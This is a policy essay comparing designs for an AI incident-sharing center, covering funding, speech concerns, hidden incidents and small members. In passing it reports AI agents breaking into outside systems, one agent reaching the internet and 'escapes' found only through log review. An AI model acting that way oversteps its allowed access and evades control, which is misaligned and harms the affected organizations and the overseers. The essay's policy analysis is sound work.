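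Someone who downloads a model and retrains it to remove its safeguards probably has no duty to report either. The California and New York laws define a frontier developer as someone who has trained a model using at least the threshold amount of computing, and a small modification takes only a tiny fraction of that. The EU's Code handles this slightly better, because developers who sign it agree to tell people who modify or build on their models how to report an incident.

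Many of the best open models come from Chinese companies, which makes enforcement harder. New York's law could cover a Chinese model running on a computer in Manhattan if the model's training passed the threshold. But the state's attorney general would struggle to collect a fine from a company with no office or money in the United States.

That leaves the organizations that run the copies, which can at least disconnect them. None of the three state laws requires these organizations to report an incident, but any member of the public may report one. A hospital that found its downloaded model attacking other computers could report it to California that day, but California would not have to tell other hospitals.

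## How could an AI center be designed?

Advocates of better AI threat sharing disagree about who should run it. IT-ISAC, the technology industry's center, wants existing centers to do the work. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan calls for a new DHS-led center, which has apparently not opened. *Before the Next Mythos Moment* (Hersman, 2026) proposes a "fusion center" where intelligence agencies and AI companies would combine what they know. Other writers favor an independent nonprofit. A fifth design, borrowed from aviation, pairs a government office that can demand reports with a voluntary center that keeps reports confidential.

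The advocates left some gaps, especially about money, so the entries marked "probably" are guesses based on similar bodies.

| Design | Who joins | Who pays | What it receives | Who may see it | What it may do in an emergency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing centers | Companies and public bodies, by sector | Mostly members, through dues | Reports of attacks that use AI | Members, as the sender's label allows | Send urgent warnings |
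| DHS center | Developers, data center operators and security agencies | Probably Congress | Incident reports, new attack methods and government intelligence | Probably members only | Send real-time alerts |
| Fusion center | Developers and intelligence agencies | Government and companies | Suspicious prompts, findings about dangerous capabilities and classified intelligence | People with clearances; others get versions without the secrets | Pass warnings between companies and government |
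| Independent body | Developers, large users of AI and perhaps states | Members and perhaps states | Incidents, near misses and flaws | Depends on the type of membership | Warn members and coordinate their response |
| Required reports plus a confidential center | Large developers must report to the office; joining the center is voluntary | Taxpayers for the office, probably a mix for the center | Serious incidents at the office, near misses at the center | Officials and victims at the office; members at the center, without names | The office may suspend a model; the center may only warn |

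### Using the centers that exist

IT-ISAC argues that AI is only one of many tools attackers use, and that nobody has built a separate center for phishing or malware. A bank must weigh an AI-written scam against every other threat it faces, and the financial sector's center already helps it do that. The government can also already send its AI intelligence to existing centers. IT-ISAC might have to compete with a new center for members, but its argument is sound, though limited.

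OpenAI similarly said in April 2026 that it wanted to "plug into the structures that government already uses" for cyber defense, according to Help Net Security's *Time to keep up with AI-driven attacks is narrowing, OpenAI says* (2026). Its pilot with MS-ISAC is part of a larger program that will give local governments, water systems, electricity providers and regional banks access to its models, according to Axios' *OpenAI launches plan to protect critical infrastructure from AI cyberattacks* (2026).

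IT-ISAC's argument is weaker for AI incidents because it is about attackers who use AI. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, there was no human attacker to track. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues write in *AI Security Priorities* (2026) that existing channels are not set up to collect reports of AI-specific incidents, remove the sensitive details and share the reports among competing developers. They also point out that few analysts understand both machine learning and cybersecurity. The National Council of ISACs has 28 member organizations, which would struggle to hire one such analyst each.

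### A new center under DHS

*AI Integrity* (2026) contains the most specific plan for a DHS center. The center would have 13 members: five developers (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI), four data center operators, and four federal agencies (the NSA, the FBI, CISA and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence). *AI Integrity* criticizes the Action Plan for focusing on industries that use AI instead of the companies that build it.

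The main attraction is the government's information. It could tell a developer which country was behind a break-in, describe how that country's hackers work, and warn of unpublished flaws in the developer's software. Companies would send back incident reports and details of new attacks. *AI Integrity* also proposes that DHS create a safe harbor so that developers can discuss attacks on the models themselves, such as data poisoning, in which someone plants harmful examples in the training data. DHS probably can't do this alone, because Congress writes the antitrust laws and other agencies enforce them.

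Thirteen members could get to know each other quickly, but a hospital or school would hear about a problem only if a member passed it on. CISA, the obvious host, has lost staff, and Geller reported that it has been missing from public discussion of the White House's AI task force.

### A fusion center for classified threats

Hersman wrote after a dispute over emergency powers. On June 12, 2026, the US government forced Anthropic to take down Mythos 5 and Fable 5, the version of Mythos with stronger safeguards. Anthropic objected that the trigger was a narrow jailbreak, a trick for getting past a model's safeguards. Rasser (2026) reports in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* that the models were offline worldwide for 18 days. Hersman calls the episode a "pickup game" in which the two sides invented the rules as they went.

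She expects biology to cause the next crisis. Companies and the government have ways to share unclassified warnings about hacking but none for biological threats, and by 2025 frontier models were outperforming 94 percent of expert virologists on one test. (The test measured knowledge, not the ability to make a weapon.)

Suppose someone spends a week asking a chatbot how to alter a particular virus. The company can see the questions but doesn't know that a foreign weapons program is working on the same virus. An intelligence agency knows about the program but can't see the questions. At the fusion center, cleared staff from both sides could make the connection.

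Companies would send the center suspicious prompts, patterns of use and findings about what their models can do, but not logs that identify users. Regulators and police could not use the reports to punish anyone, and the center would not spy or enforce the law itself. Companies and government would jointly govern the center and share its costs and staff.

Most employees of AI companies would never see the intelligence. Security clearances take a long time, and Hersman expects the cleared group to stay small and limited to US citizens. For some other people, she proposes one-time briefings on particular secrets, along with versions of reports that leave the secrets out. Election officials learned how much such versions matter in 2018, when some classified briefings came without one.

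Export-control law is another obstacle. A company that shares weapons-related findings may be breaking it, so keeping quiet can be legally safer. Hersman thinks Congress may have to change the law.

In a crisis, the fusion center would send warnings. Hersman does not propose letting it take a model offline, and that power would probably ruin the center. Anthropic says it lost 18 days of business in June because of a jailbreak. Companies that feared a shutdown might hide jailbreaks, which are among the things a center most needs them to report.

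### An independent body

Gekker and colleagues recommend a dedicated organization for AI security but leave open whether government or industry should lead it. They suggest membership fees, different levels of access, and a duty to contribute. The study's participants, more than 20 leaders and experts, ranked information sharing as the field's second most important priority. They say that information-sharing centers have "proven effective" in other sectors, but the available evidence doesn't support a claim that strong.

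An article in Lawfare, a website on law and national security, discusses a self-regulator that would write rules for AI companies and gives a reason to keep it outside government. The president can now remove the leaders of independent agencies at will, so any agency is open to political control, and independence has to come from a nonprofit's board. This reasoning also applies to an information-sharing center.

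An AI center would need several funders to be independent, because a board isn't enough by itself. The election center belonged to a nonprofit but still depended on CISA for funding. States could be among the funders, since at least 13 already buy statewide membership in CIS's services.

### What aviation separates

Pilots, air traffic controllers and mechanics can report a mistake or near miss in confidence to the Aviation Safety Reporting System. NASA runs it for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), as *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) explains, so the people who read the reports do not work for the agency that can suspend a pilot's license. FAA rules forbid the agency to use the reports for enforcement, except those about accidents or crimes, which the confidential system does not cover. Aircraft operators must report accidents to a separate investigator, the National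 Transportation Safety Board.

The European Union also combines mandatory and voluntary aviation reports, removes names from them, and protects the people who make them. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) suggests a similar approach for the AI Act's duty to report serious incidents. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), the legal scholar Chatzipanagiotis would separate AI incident reports from liability and establish independent investigators.

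For AI, the required half could look like the plan in Cilluffo and Sellers (2026), *The president has called for AI leadership. Here’s the mission*. Developers would have to preserve the evidence of serious incidents and report them quickly to the government and the affected organizations. The three state laws don't require reports to affected organizations. Officials could temporarily suspend a model if its developer could not control its risks.

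The voluntary half could accept reports from individual employees, which the election center did not do because its members were offices. For example, a member of the OpenAI team that saw an agent reach the internet in May 2026 could have reported the near miss to a confidential center, and its analysts might then have asked other developers to check their own agents.

But removing an employee's name would hide very little, because only a handful of people at one developer might know about a particular escape, whereas a pilot is one of many thousands. Investigators also usually know when a plane has crashed, but nobody noticed the break-ins by Anthropic's models until Anthropic reviewed its own records.

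### If the main funder leaves

MS-ISAC lost most of its members after its federal funding ended, and the election center lost its live situation room. A DHS center would face the same danger. The fusion center would be even more vulnerable, because companies could replace the government's funding but not its intelligence or its power to grant clearances.

Centers that rely on dues, such as FS-ISAC, have more secure funding. Dues might be less reliable for an independent AI center because there are so few frontier developers. A developer that paid a third of the budget could leave and take that money with it, or threaten to leave in order to influence the center's decisions.

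A legal duty to report would survive a budget cut, but if the cut left the office without staff, it would only collect the reports. The voluntary center that partners with the office would be as vulnerable to cuts as any other center with the same funding.

### If critics say it polices speech

The two government-run designs would be the most open to criticism. The fusion center would hold prompts, and people often write prompts without expecting anyone to read them. Hersman would exclude identifiable logs, but a long series of questions can still reveal who asked them. A DHS center would also inherit the department's reputation from 2020.

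Moving the work to a private body would only partly help. The Election Integrity Partnership was also private, and critics objected largely to its closeness to CISA. IT-ISAC keeps more distance from the government, so critics would have less to object to.

An office that receives mandatory reports would face the least political risk if its reporting triggers were as narrow as California's. Deaths, stolen model weights and loss of control have little to do with anyone's political opinions. The voluntary center would still receive misuse reports and bear the political risk that comes with them.

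### If a large member hides an incident

None of the four voluntary designs could make a developer report an incident, just as nobody could make Arizona report its 2025 hack sooner. The June takedown makes this problem worse for any center inside the government, because a developer may doubt that a promise to keep reports away from enforcement would hold in a crisis.

Developers sometimes admit embarrassing incidents. Cilluffo and Sellers note that in September 2026 Google disclosed that its Gemini model had got into three real companies' systems during testing. But Google did so after similar disclosures involving models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, and it is easier for a company to admit an incident after its competitors have done the same.

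A voluntary center is more likely to discover a hidden incident if its members include the organizations that AI agents attack, as well as developers. A center with only developers as members would probably never have received the files from the RubyGems attack, which contained clues pointing to OpenAI. In November the White House task force discussed how to encourage operators in banking, energy and emergency services to report AI-powered attacks, according to EconoTimes. If those reports reached a center, its analysts could compare them with what developers had admitted.

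The paired design works best here because the office can penalize failures to report, and the confidential center can take reports from employees whose managers don't report. The penalty would have to be much larger than California's $1 million.

### If small members cannot act

Many local governments have fewer than five dedicated security employees, according to SC Media's *Center for Internet Security partners with OpenAI for AI cybersecurity pilot* (2026). Water utilities have a similar problem. The head of the sector's center named poor security habits at smaller utilities among the sector's biggest weaknesses, Starks reports in *WaterISAC reckons with range of threats after summer of cyberattacks* (2026).

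The DHS and fusion centers avoid this problem only by leaving small organizations out. Existing centers would handle the problem best, because they know what equipment their members use and can write a warning for a clinic or a water plant. An independent body could do the same if the clinic could afford its fee.

Better-written warnings won't help an office that has nobody to read them. The election center's automatic blocking service protected even clerks who never opened an alert. An AI center could copy this by having schools agree in advance that their chatbot supplier may switch off a risky feature when the center sends a warning. But one false alarm could then switch the feature off in thousands of schools at once.

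### How the designs compare

| Design | Funder leaves | Speech accusation | Hidden incident | Small members |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing centers | Good where members pay | Fair | Poor, unless a victim reports it | Fair |
| DHS center | Poor | Poor | Poor | Poor, because they don't belong |
| Fusion center | Poor | Poor | Poor | Poor, because they don't belong |
| Independent body | Good if no funder dominates | Fair | Poor, unless a victim reports it | Fair if fees are low |
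| Required reports plus a confidential center | Fair | Good for the office, fair for the center | Good if penalties are large | Fair if small organizations can join |

The judgments about funding have the best evidence, because MS-ISAC and the election center lost their main funder. The evidence about small members is also direct, though it comes from hacking alerts rather than warnings about AI models. The judgments about speech are based on one bitter dispute, and a center that never handled election posts might not provoke another.

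The judgments about hidden incidents rest mostly on analogy. The 2026 cases show that developers can miss their own incidents or delay disclosing them, but nobody has tried a confidential channel for AI engineers, and aviation's success with such a channel for pilots may not carry over. The fusion center's ratings are also guesses. Hersman recommends testing the design through exercises with officials and company staff, which would be a cheap way to learn whether companies would share information.

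On these ratings, the best choice is a mandatory reporting office combined with existing centers, which would pass the office's warnings to their members. The fusion center scores badly because most of these tests concern things it was never meant to do. It may still be the only workable design for biological threats, since no other could handle the classified part of the evidence.

### Safeguards and their costs

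A center's charter should list what it accepts and what it refuses. Gekker and colleagues recommend this to prevent mission creep, but they want the limits to be flexible enough to change as AI does. The election center's very broad definition of a false post shows the risk in that flexibility. A reasonable compromise is to let the board widen the scope only by a recorded public vote. Requiring a vote would slow the center's response to new kinds of incidents, and the center would have to turn some worried callers away.

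A ban on handling lawful speech is hard to write because analysts often can't tell whether speech is lawful until they have investigated it. A simpler rule would be to refuse any report about what someone has said in public, unless it is part of a fraud or a hack. Under that rule, the center would have to ignore some foreign fakes and posts with the wrong election date.

A center with several funders wouldn't lose all its money if one left. If no funder provided more than 20 percent of the budget and the center kept half a year's spending in reserve, the reserve could cover the loss of its biggest funder for two and a half years. However, the center would have to raise money from more sources, including some of the companies it may need to warn others about. *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, suggests a way to reduce the pressure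 such companies could exert. It proposes that AI companies promise outside evaluators several years of money and model access in one agreement, so that they can't quietly withdraw either. A center could ask its AI company funders for the same terms.

States and affected operators, such as hospitals, need seats on the board as well as membership. Lawfare's article warns that established companies would want a self-regulator's membership rules to favor them, and developers could seek the same advantage in an AI center. State and local officials dominated the election council, but the election center's member committee was only advisory and could not protect the center's funding. The AI center's board should therefore control the budget. A hospital might be suing a developer that sits on the same board, so members would have to leave the room when the board discussed their own cases.

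The center should publish how many reports of each kind it receives, how long it takes to send a warning, and how many members say they acted on it. With so few developers, even these totals could reveal which company reported an incident. If the center reported one agent escape in a quarter, journalists would start calling every developer. Publishing once a year would make the company harder to identify, but the public would also wait longer to find out if the center was slow.

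Outside auditors could check that the center keeps to its scope. If 2 percent of its reports broke the rules on speech, an auditor who read 200 of them at random would have a 98 percent chance of finding at least one violation. The auditor would need access to some of the center's most sensitive records, which would create another way for those records to leak. But if the election center had published an audit like that every year, its members would have had independent evidence of how well it kept to its scope to show Congress in 2025.
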